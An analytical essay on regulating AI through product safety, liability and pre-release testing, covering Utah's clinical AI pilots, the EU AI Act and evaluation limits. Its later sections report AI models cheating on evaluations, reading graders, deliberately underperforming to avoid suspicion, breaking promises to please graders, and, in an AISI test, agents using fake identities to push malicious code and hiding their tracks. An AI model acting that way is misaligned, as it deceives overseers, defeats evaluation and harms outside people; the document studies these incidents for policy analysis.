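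A hundred patients is a small number for finding rare faults. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, physicians who caught every mistake would still have about a 61 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Over 500 patients the chance falls to about 8 percent, but by then most of the prescriptions have gone out before anyone checked them. According to Fadul, Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps with rare mistakes if those cases resembled the patients who now sign up. The low risk of the permitted treatments is probably the better safeguard, because most mistakes should be easy to correct.

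Utah's officials have compared AI oversight with medical training, though not in explaining the Nolla stages. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the AI office for the state's medical licensing board, lists four models for long-term regulation. In one, based on physician licensure, the FDA would evaluate training and the state would then monitor a "digital residency". The other three draw on collaborative practice under a physician, clinical trials, and continuous monitoring of software. Fadul and the office's director, Zach Boyd, described the acne pilot to KSL as a test. Fadul called it "a chance to do it live", and Boyd spoke of letting an unusual business model run for a while to see whether it was beneficial. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, makes the comparison with medical training more directly and would govern clinical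 AI through supervised practice, as happened with nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Bressman also favours licensing AI roughly as states license clinicians, but considers Utah's pilots a poor version of this. American medical licensing became reliable only after national bodies had agreed on what a doctor must learn, and no such standard exists for AI. He objects that companies define their own benchmarks and study performance after they have started treating people. In response to the first objection, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that companies may propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them, with advice from outside clinicians, and then publishes them. This is a fair answer to that objection, but there is still no common standard because each pilot has its own agreement.

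Utah has moved much faster on liability than Britain did with cars. Every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, and a company must insure itself or buy malpractice cover before it enrols its first patient. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

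Utah now proposes to write some of this into general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill of 24 November that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider examined the particular recommendation for the particular patient before it took effect. Checking afterwards or checking only a sample would not count, so only the first of Nolla's three stages appears to meet the definition. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, for malpractice, as they could sue a doctor.

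## Product safety law: the EU AI Act

The European Union modelled its AI Act mainly on its rules for goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. These rules let a maker meet one set of requirements and then sell in every member state, so they were a natural choice for lawmakers who wanted a single market for AI.

### How a toy reaches the shops

Suppose a company wants to sell a wooden rattle for babies. EU law sets broad safety goals, called essential requirements. One requires that a toy for children under three, and any part that could come off it, be too big to swallow or inhale. European standards bodies set out the technical details in harmonised standards, which they write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following the standard for toys, a technician pulls, twists and drops the rattle, then checks whether any loose piece fits inside a cylinder about the size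 of a small child's throat.

The company may ignore the standard and show in some other way that the rattle is safe. If it follows the standard, though, the authorities presume that the rattle meets the requirements the standard covers, a legal benefit called a presumption of conformity.

The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements. A toy maker that has applied the standards in full can do the assessment itself. If no standard covers the toy, the maker must send a sample to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated for the job. Lift makers always need a notified body, because a faulty lift can kill its passengers.

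The company then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the rattle. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, and no official has to approve the toy before it goes on sale. Most government checks come later, through market surveillance. Inspectors test goods already on sale and can order the maker to withdraw unsafe ones or recall them from people's homes.

All of this depends on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares. The small-parts test applies to a rattle but not to a model railway for ten-year-olds. A maker cannot avoid the test by printing "not suitable for children under three" on a rattle, because the warning would contradict the toy's obvious purpose. The maker must also allow for foreseeable behaviour, such as a baby chewing the handle.

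### The 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2024) observes that the Act's tools came from conventional product safety, liability and cybersecurity law. The proposal banned a few practices, such as some social scoring by public authorities, and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system could be high-risk because it was part of a product the EU already regulated, such as a medical device, or because its purpose fell in a sensitive area such as education, employment or policing.

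The provider, usually the company that develops the system, would follow much the same steps as the toy maker. The essential requirements covered matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and harmonised standards would supply the details. The provider would carry out a conformity assessment, then add the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. If the system was for a sensitive area, the assessment would usually not involve a notified body. Market surveillance authorities could order a recall.

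The proposal also took over the concepts that determine when these steps apply. A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so ranking software might fall outside the rules when it sorts holiday photographs but under them when it sorts job applicants. The provider must complete the assessment before placing the system on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a later change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects either compliance or the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider can describe the expected changes in advance, much as a device maker can in the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

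Product safety law was an imperfect fit even for AI systems with one purpose. The proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which Kretschmer and colleagues consider incompatible with the statistics behind machine learning. Unlike a physical defect such as a loose wheel, errors in a dataset can be counted only by someone who already knows the truth, and the truth may change after the developer collects the data. Lawmakers later softened the wording to require data to be free of errors only as far as possible and in view of the intended purpose. Kretschmer and colleagues also doubt that human oversight would work, because people cannot check every output of a large system, and a sample may contain none of the rare outputs that matter most.

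### Models without an intended purpose

General-purpose models caused a deeper problem, which Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace to a White Paper of February 2020. In it, the Commission proposed to judge an application's risk by its sector and intended use. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose in this sense. The Commission nevertheless kept this approach in its 2021 proposal. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shape later ones.

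Boine and Rolnick also argue that policymakers had come to think of AI as statistical software. A prominent example was COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Its purpose can be stated in one sentence, and the main worry was bias in its predictions. The concept of intended purpose suited this view of AI well. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, lawmakers saw a large gap in the draft, but they were already late in the process. Boine and Rolnick compare the additions that followed to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

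The Council, which represents the member states' governments, first tried to extend the existing scheme to general-purpose AI. Under its version, systems that might be put to a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. The requirement would have made providers responsible for uses in hiring, policing and education at once, without knowing the details of any of them. The exemption risked letting them avoid that responsibility by adding a line to the manual.

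The European Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. The final Act of 2024 is closer to this approach, with a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. There are exemptions for some open-source models.

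A second tier covers models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider can argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

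Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a poor predictor of how people will use the model. Its advantage is that developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to ability.

The detailed duties are in a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. Drafting started in autumn 2024, and the Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late (Khutsishvili, 2025, *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards. However, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity (European Parliament briefing), so a developer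 that follows the Code has less legal protection than a toy maker that follows the toy standard.

Some of the Code concerns the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8, under which a provider divides four responsibilities among its staff: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must give these people enough money, information and computing power, and promote "a healthy risk culture". This is closer to bank supervision than to product law, which sometimes covers a factory's quality control too, but mainly to make sure that each item matches the approved design.

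| | Toy | High-risk AI system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it under the rules | Use in play by children | Intended purpose, or role in a regulated product | Capabilities, presumed from training compute |
| Where the details are | Harmonised standards | Harmonised standards, mostly unfinished | Voluntary Code of Practice |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment and CE mark | Conformity assessment and CE mark | Provider's own evaluation, with no CE mark |
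| Main enforcer | National authorities | National authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Strongest remedy | Recall | Recall | Recall |

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models keeps the general framework of product law, with a provider, a market and a power to remove products from that market. It drops the intended purpose and the certificate, which in toy safety law connect the way a toy is tested to the way it will be used.

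### The Act in December 2026

The parts of the Act that follow product law most closely are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. National governments were also late. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance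 by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time. This seems fair about the law's content, but the delay did solve a practical problem, because providers certifying a system without standards would have had to guess what the requirements meant.

The rules for models took effect sooner. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the powers this gives the Commission. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, and order the provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, or order a recall. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,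 whichever is higher, even for a misleading answer to a request for information.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, to more than thirty providers. By then the Commission also had a more urgent case. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

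In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

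*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer whose unreleased model attacks someone during a test could argue that there was no regulated product yet. The Commission could answer that, according to the Act's recitals, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Toy safety inspectors don't face this dispute, because a prototype toy cannot leave the workshop and harm a child in another country.

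Recalls also work differently for AI models than for physical products. If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the company can switch it off for the whole EU in a day, far faster than a manufacturer could collect a million products from customers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a recall cannot retrieve the copies people already have. A model that is unavailable in Europe can also still attack European computers from a server in California.

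The Commission also has limited capacity to check models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff just before enforcement began. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute and evaluation results. Toy makers also declare their own compliance, but an inspector can check a toy in an afternoon.

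### Regulating models or uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model is the wrong thing to regulate, partly because its uses are so varied. Systems that screen tenants, borrowers and job applicants all help someone make a decision, so one set of rules about discrimination and explanation suits them all. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but its other uses raise different concerns, such as unsuitable content in children's stories, leaks of clients' secrets in legal drafting and security flaws in code. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are easy to measure but reveal little about any particular harm, so rules for models tend to be broad but shallow.

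The second distinction concerns evaluation. Developers of a task-specific system can hold back some data with known answers and measure how often the system answers correctly. The test has a clear target and covers the situations the system is meant for, and other testers can reproduce the results. General-purpose models have no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but the scores are often poor predictors of performance in real work.

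Wang and colleagues add that general-purpose models raise legal questions that were much less prominent before, which brings in different experts and interest groups. Finally, they write that many companies are involved in making and using these models, so it is harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. A company that assembles car seats also relies on suppliers, but it chooses the parts for one known use.

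They recommend that lawmakers target uses and effects, rely only sparingly on technical measures such as compute, and consider everything that contributes to a harm, including factors other than AI. If a model helps someone make a weapon, for example, lawmakers could also control the materials.

This advice suits hiring, lending and medicine, where an agency already exists and the harm is recognisable. It is less helpful for the incidents of July 2026. When a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, there is no customer and no application to regulate, and the relevant facts are the model's abilities and the developer's precautions. The EU's division, which judges systems by use and models by capability, therefore looks more reasonable than either Wang and colleagues or Boine and Rolnick would suggest. Boine and Rolnick were also writing about a draft, before lawmakers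 agreed on the systemic-risk tier.

Khutsishvili objects to the Act's categories. Lawmakers used the term "general-purpose AI" more than researchers did, and she fears that a fixed legal definition will preserve an outdated picture of the technology. She also thinks that treating systemic risk as a property of the model draws attention away from the settings in which people use it. The Commission can update the compute threshold without a new law, which partly answers the first objection, but it can't redefine a general-purpose model as easily.

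### Who is the provider after fine-tuning?

Product law depends on identifying who made the product, which is difficult when one company changes another's model. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, ranks the ways of changing a model from lightest to most extensive. The lightest are writing special instructions for the model and adjusting settings such as "temperature", which controls how varied the answers are. A company can also connect the model to its own documents, so that the model looks up facts before answering. Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on extra data, which changes its weights. The most extensive is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

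A recruitment company might take a model that another developer trained using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tune it on the company's past hiring decisions using 3 × 10²¹ operations, and sell the result to employers as a tool for ranking applicants.

The first legal question is whether the company is now the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. In this case, the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train and the company used a ten-thousandth of that, so the original developer remains the provider.

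However, the company is the provider of an AI system, because it sells a tool under its own name. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk purpose, so from December 2027 the company will have to carry out the conformity assessment. It did not build the underlying model and probably cannot see the original training data, so it has to rely on the documentation that the Act requires the developer to supply.

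Fine-tuning that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks may make the model much more dangerous, but it takes so little compute that the one-third rule would not make the modifier a provider. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a check on whether the change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. This would cover the cyberattack example, but a small company would find it harder to know in advance whether its changes made it a provider. They therefore propose simpler compliance for small firms, without reducing their liability.

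### When the product hurts someone

Product safety law is meant to keep dangerous goods off the market. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures someone. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity would make proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help an applicant unfairly rejected by the recruitment tool, who would need to rely on discrimination law.

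According to Hacker and Holweg, a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive. They want the AI Act and the directive to use the same test, so that a new provider is always also a new manufacturer. Otherwise a company could be responsible for a model under one law and not under the other.

One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a maintenance assistant that looks up answers in a factory's repair manuals. If a manual is out of date, a worker may follow the assistant's advice and get hurt. They argue that the model's developer should generally not be liable for a risk that comes only from how a customer uses the model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the same task. If the original shows no problem, the fault probably lies in the customisation.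 The comparison is useful but not decisive because, as they note, even redundant wording in a question can make a model's answer much worse.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for American states, puts more of the burden on the developer. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The bill would settle this for frontier models by declaring them to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

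A developer would escape liability as manufacturer only by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and connecting the model to documents would not count as such alterations, so the developer in the factory example would remain the manufacturer. The injured worker would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts would decide this under existing doctrines, but would also consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, how the developer had managed risks and how well it had tested the model before release. If the developer failed to keep the relevant records for six years, the court could hold that failure against it.

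### Whether AI is a product

*AI Is Not A Product*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues against treating AI as a product. Its first objection is that product rules address harms one at a time. The same knowledge and skill at explaining make a model a good tutor for children and a useful assistant for criminals, and a developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Liability law does not excuse a company from a claim because its model has helped many other people. Leicht expects each interest group to ask for restrictions in its own field, until the restrictions together block large benefits that nobody was defending.

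This is partly wrong about liability. In many American states, a court deciding whether a design is defective weighs its risks against its usefulness, and often asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The institute's bill would leave this doctrine in place, so a developer could argue that the only way to prevent the harm was to make the model much less useful. But the court would still be comparing designs of one model after one injury, and could hardly weigh AI's effects on medicine or employment.

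Leicht also argues that autonomous agents break the link between a tool and the person responsible for it. An agent may work for many people at once or act on vague instructions, and its developer cannot predict in detail what it will do. A company that is liable however careful it has been may decide not to release the agent. The bill prevents developers from using the excuse that the agent acted on its own, so victims know whom to sue. It doesn't make the agent easier to predict, but it gives developers a reason to delay release until they can control it. People will disagree about whether this delay is a drawback of the law or its purpose.

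Some harms also come from many products together. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no examination of the first iPhone would have shown it. AI companions could have a similar effect. Product rules can do little about such harms, whether they work through certificates or lawsuits. Leicht adds that product rules miss models that developers use only internally. This is true of rules that apply only once a company places a model on the market. But the Future of Life Institute bill counts a company's own use as deployment, so an outsider harmed by such a model might be able to sue.

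Leicht would focus on the inputs of AI development, through transparency rules for developers, broader rules for companies, and policies on who controls data and computing power. This would mean accepting some scams, crimes and lost jobs that tighter product rules might have prevented. The EU already does some of this, since the compute threshold measures an input and Commitment 8 is a rule for companies.

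Defenders of product law reply that it is more flexible than its critics acknowledge. Essential requirements are goals, so the EU could apply them to toys with microchips without starting again, and standards bodies can change the details without a new Act. Companies also know the procedure, and Leicht concedes that an established blueprint makes a proposal easier to pass. Governments can also enforce product law against foreign companies, because even if they cannot send inspectors into a Californian laboratory, they can keep its products out of their own markets.

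The flexibility argument is the weakest of these for now, because standards are supposed to supply the detail and nearly all of them are missing. Familiarity helps most with AI inside lifts, toys and medical devices, whose makers already know the procedure. The EU's power over its market is considerable, and OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the Commission's questions because they want to sell in Europe. This power protects the EU less against a model that its developer has not yet offered for sale.

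## Laboratory testing before release

Product safety law relies on laboratories to find dangerous products before people buy them. In a typical crash test, technicians send a new car into a barrier at a set speed with dummies in the seats. Sensors in each dummy record how suddenly its head slows down and how far its chest compresses.

A crash test is informative because the specimen is fixed, engineers can reproduce the common kinds of collision, the measurements have a known link to injury, and the car's steel bends the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Evaluations of general-purpose AI models only partly meet each of these conditions.

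### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, but its answers to the same question can vary because most models generate their words partly at random. A tester who asks a question once sees only one of many possible answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this variation matters. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or rearrange the objects in a picture.

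The team asked 18 models each question six times. On single tries, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

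Requiring consistency magnifies small differences. Suppose a model answers one question correctly five times out of six. Of the fifteen ways to pick four of those six answers, only five contain no wrong answer, so the model scores one in three for that question and can score no higher for the family. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by about 7 points on single tries but by 29 points on consistency.

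If the errors had fallen at random, the five best models would have averaged only about 60 percent on the stricter measure. They did better because they tended to get the same questions wrong every time, which left more families of questions without any error. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. A tester who left out that variant would have missed the problem, however often she repeated the others. Crash tests don't need to be repeated for each paint color, because color doesn't affect the result.

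The tester also has to choose the model's settings. Many models can write out more or less reasoning before they answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 percent for consistency at low effort and 68 percent at its highest, so a published score may not apply to the cheaper setting a customer uses. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, and perception errors accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers.

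These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Four people also tried each original question without tools, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three solved. Even on the remaining questions, only 91 percent of people's answers were right. The team did not ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so we don't know from this study whether people are more consistent than the best models.

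The results suggest that people are poor judges of which tasks will be difficult for a model. The human testers were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for the testers but among the hardest for the models. An examiner can usually assume that a person who solves hard problems can also solve easy ones, but that assumption is unsafe with a model.

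### What a police force can test

All of Google's questions have a correct answer, but much of the work people give general-purpose models does not. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines what this means for the police, one of the first public services to use purpose-built AI.

Testers can check a face-matching tool, like other task-specific systems, against known answers. Developers have to do this to build the tool, so they have done much of the safety testing by the time it works. A police force can then break down the error rate by ethnicity, sex or age. Other forces can learn from the results because they use the tool for the same task. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some purpose-built tools were biased, but researchers could measure the bias and challenge it.

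Local testing loses most of this when a general-purpose model replaces the purpose-built tool. A force can have the model summarise witness statements by writing a prompt, without defining what makes a summary good. Several different summaries of a statement may be acceptable, and one with no false sentences can still mislead by leaving something out. Bias may lie in the choice of words, for instance if the model describes people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed" when they behave alike. The force also can't be sure how the summary will be used. A supervisor may rely on what looked like routine paperwork to decide whether to act on a safeguarding concern.

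Relins and Birks object to relying on officers to check every summary, because an officer can notice a missing fact only by reading the statement, which is the work the model was supposed to save. They recommend that forces use narrow tools where available, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks.

The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it probably understates what a force could do. A force could take 200 old statements, ask detectives to list the facts that any summary must contain, and count how many the model leaves out. This would be a useful test of the model on one task, but it would take far more work than writing the prompt, and the force would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model. The results would also be of little use in predicting how the model would perform on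 the next task an officer tried. Above all, the force could start using the model without running the test, whereas the developers of a face-matching tool could not have built it without measuring errors.

### From a score to a harm

The time horizon, one of the best-known measurements of AI, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

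This progress makes measurement harder, because testers can find a model's limit only with tasks that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR then had, and Understanding AI reports that estimates of its limit ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A crash laboratory, by contrast, can use the same barrier to test successive generations of cars.

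METR has also added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks cover work that automatic marking misses, but the results depend on the markers' opinions.

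The time a task takes people is an uneven scale for measuring its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

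Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would measure a model's ability, which is only loosely linked to harm. In a car crash, by contrast, greater deceleration is worse for anyone's head. A model that can do 27 hours of software work might repair a hospital's network or help someone attack it, depending on who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

### When the model recognises the test

Products have occasionally behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

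Some of this behaviour is cheating. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported more detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding the runs with cheating would have removed data from some of the most informative tasks and left the estimate too uncertain to use. METR considered none of the figures robust.

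*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects further evidence that models recognise when they are being assessed. It cites work from 2025 in which unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 often searched for the program that graded them and read it. In 2026, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of the sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Another Anthropic model, Mythos, gained access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Mythos example shows only that such behaviour is possible and doesn't establish how common it is.

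A model that tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its output in training, will act the same as a model that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and gave them opposite information about the grader by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate behavior they had read about.

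The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version from an o3 training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
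| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78 during training. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to three models they had each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for each model.

These results limit what a tester can conclude from a pass. The late version kept its promise in 91 percent of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and a tester who saw only those runs would have rated it honest. That rating would have been accurate, but only for situations in which the model expected honesty to score well. The tester could not have known from it what the same model would do if it expected a different reward or thought nobody was checking.

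The percentages come from unfinished versions without safety training, tested in one coding environment after researchers had taught them false information, so they do not estimate how often a model on sale breaks promises. The tendency to side with the grader grew on some of the coding and honesty tests, but not equally on all of them. Developers may not be able to train it away, because penalising a model for bad behaviour in a test may only teach it more about what that test rewards.

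### Harm before release

Technicians can wreck a car in a closed hall without hurting anyone, but an AI evaluation with internet access can affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes how such access led to nineteen unsanctioned actions. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a security problem, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The actions took place on the live internet in ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

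In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

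To see what a capable attacker could do with the models, AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents had therefore not broken out of a sealed environment. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought it necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the problem only by exceeding its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI might have learned less about real attacks from a sealed test, but the open test gave the agents more opportunity to cause damage.

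AISI does not know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, recognising a test may have made it behave worse. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model will always behave better when it knows it is being tested.

A release test also comes too late to prevent harm from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Engineers can have a new model write code, run experiments and help develop its successor. They may give it access to valuable company systems for this work, and a mistake or unauthorised action there can do damage before the model has any customers. If the company never releases the model, it does not go through a release test.

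METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how important internal use has become. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

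A government could require evaluations before a model's first internal use, or at intervals during training. Testers would then be examining an unfinished model, whose behavior could still change. The early version of o3, for example, was much less sensitive to the grader's preferences than the version that training later produced. Early tests can prevent more harm, but their results go out of date sooner, so testers would have to repeat them as training continued.

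### What tests can still do

Evaluations are still useful, but they are better at revealing dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, it has the ability, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, more reasoning or better tools.

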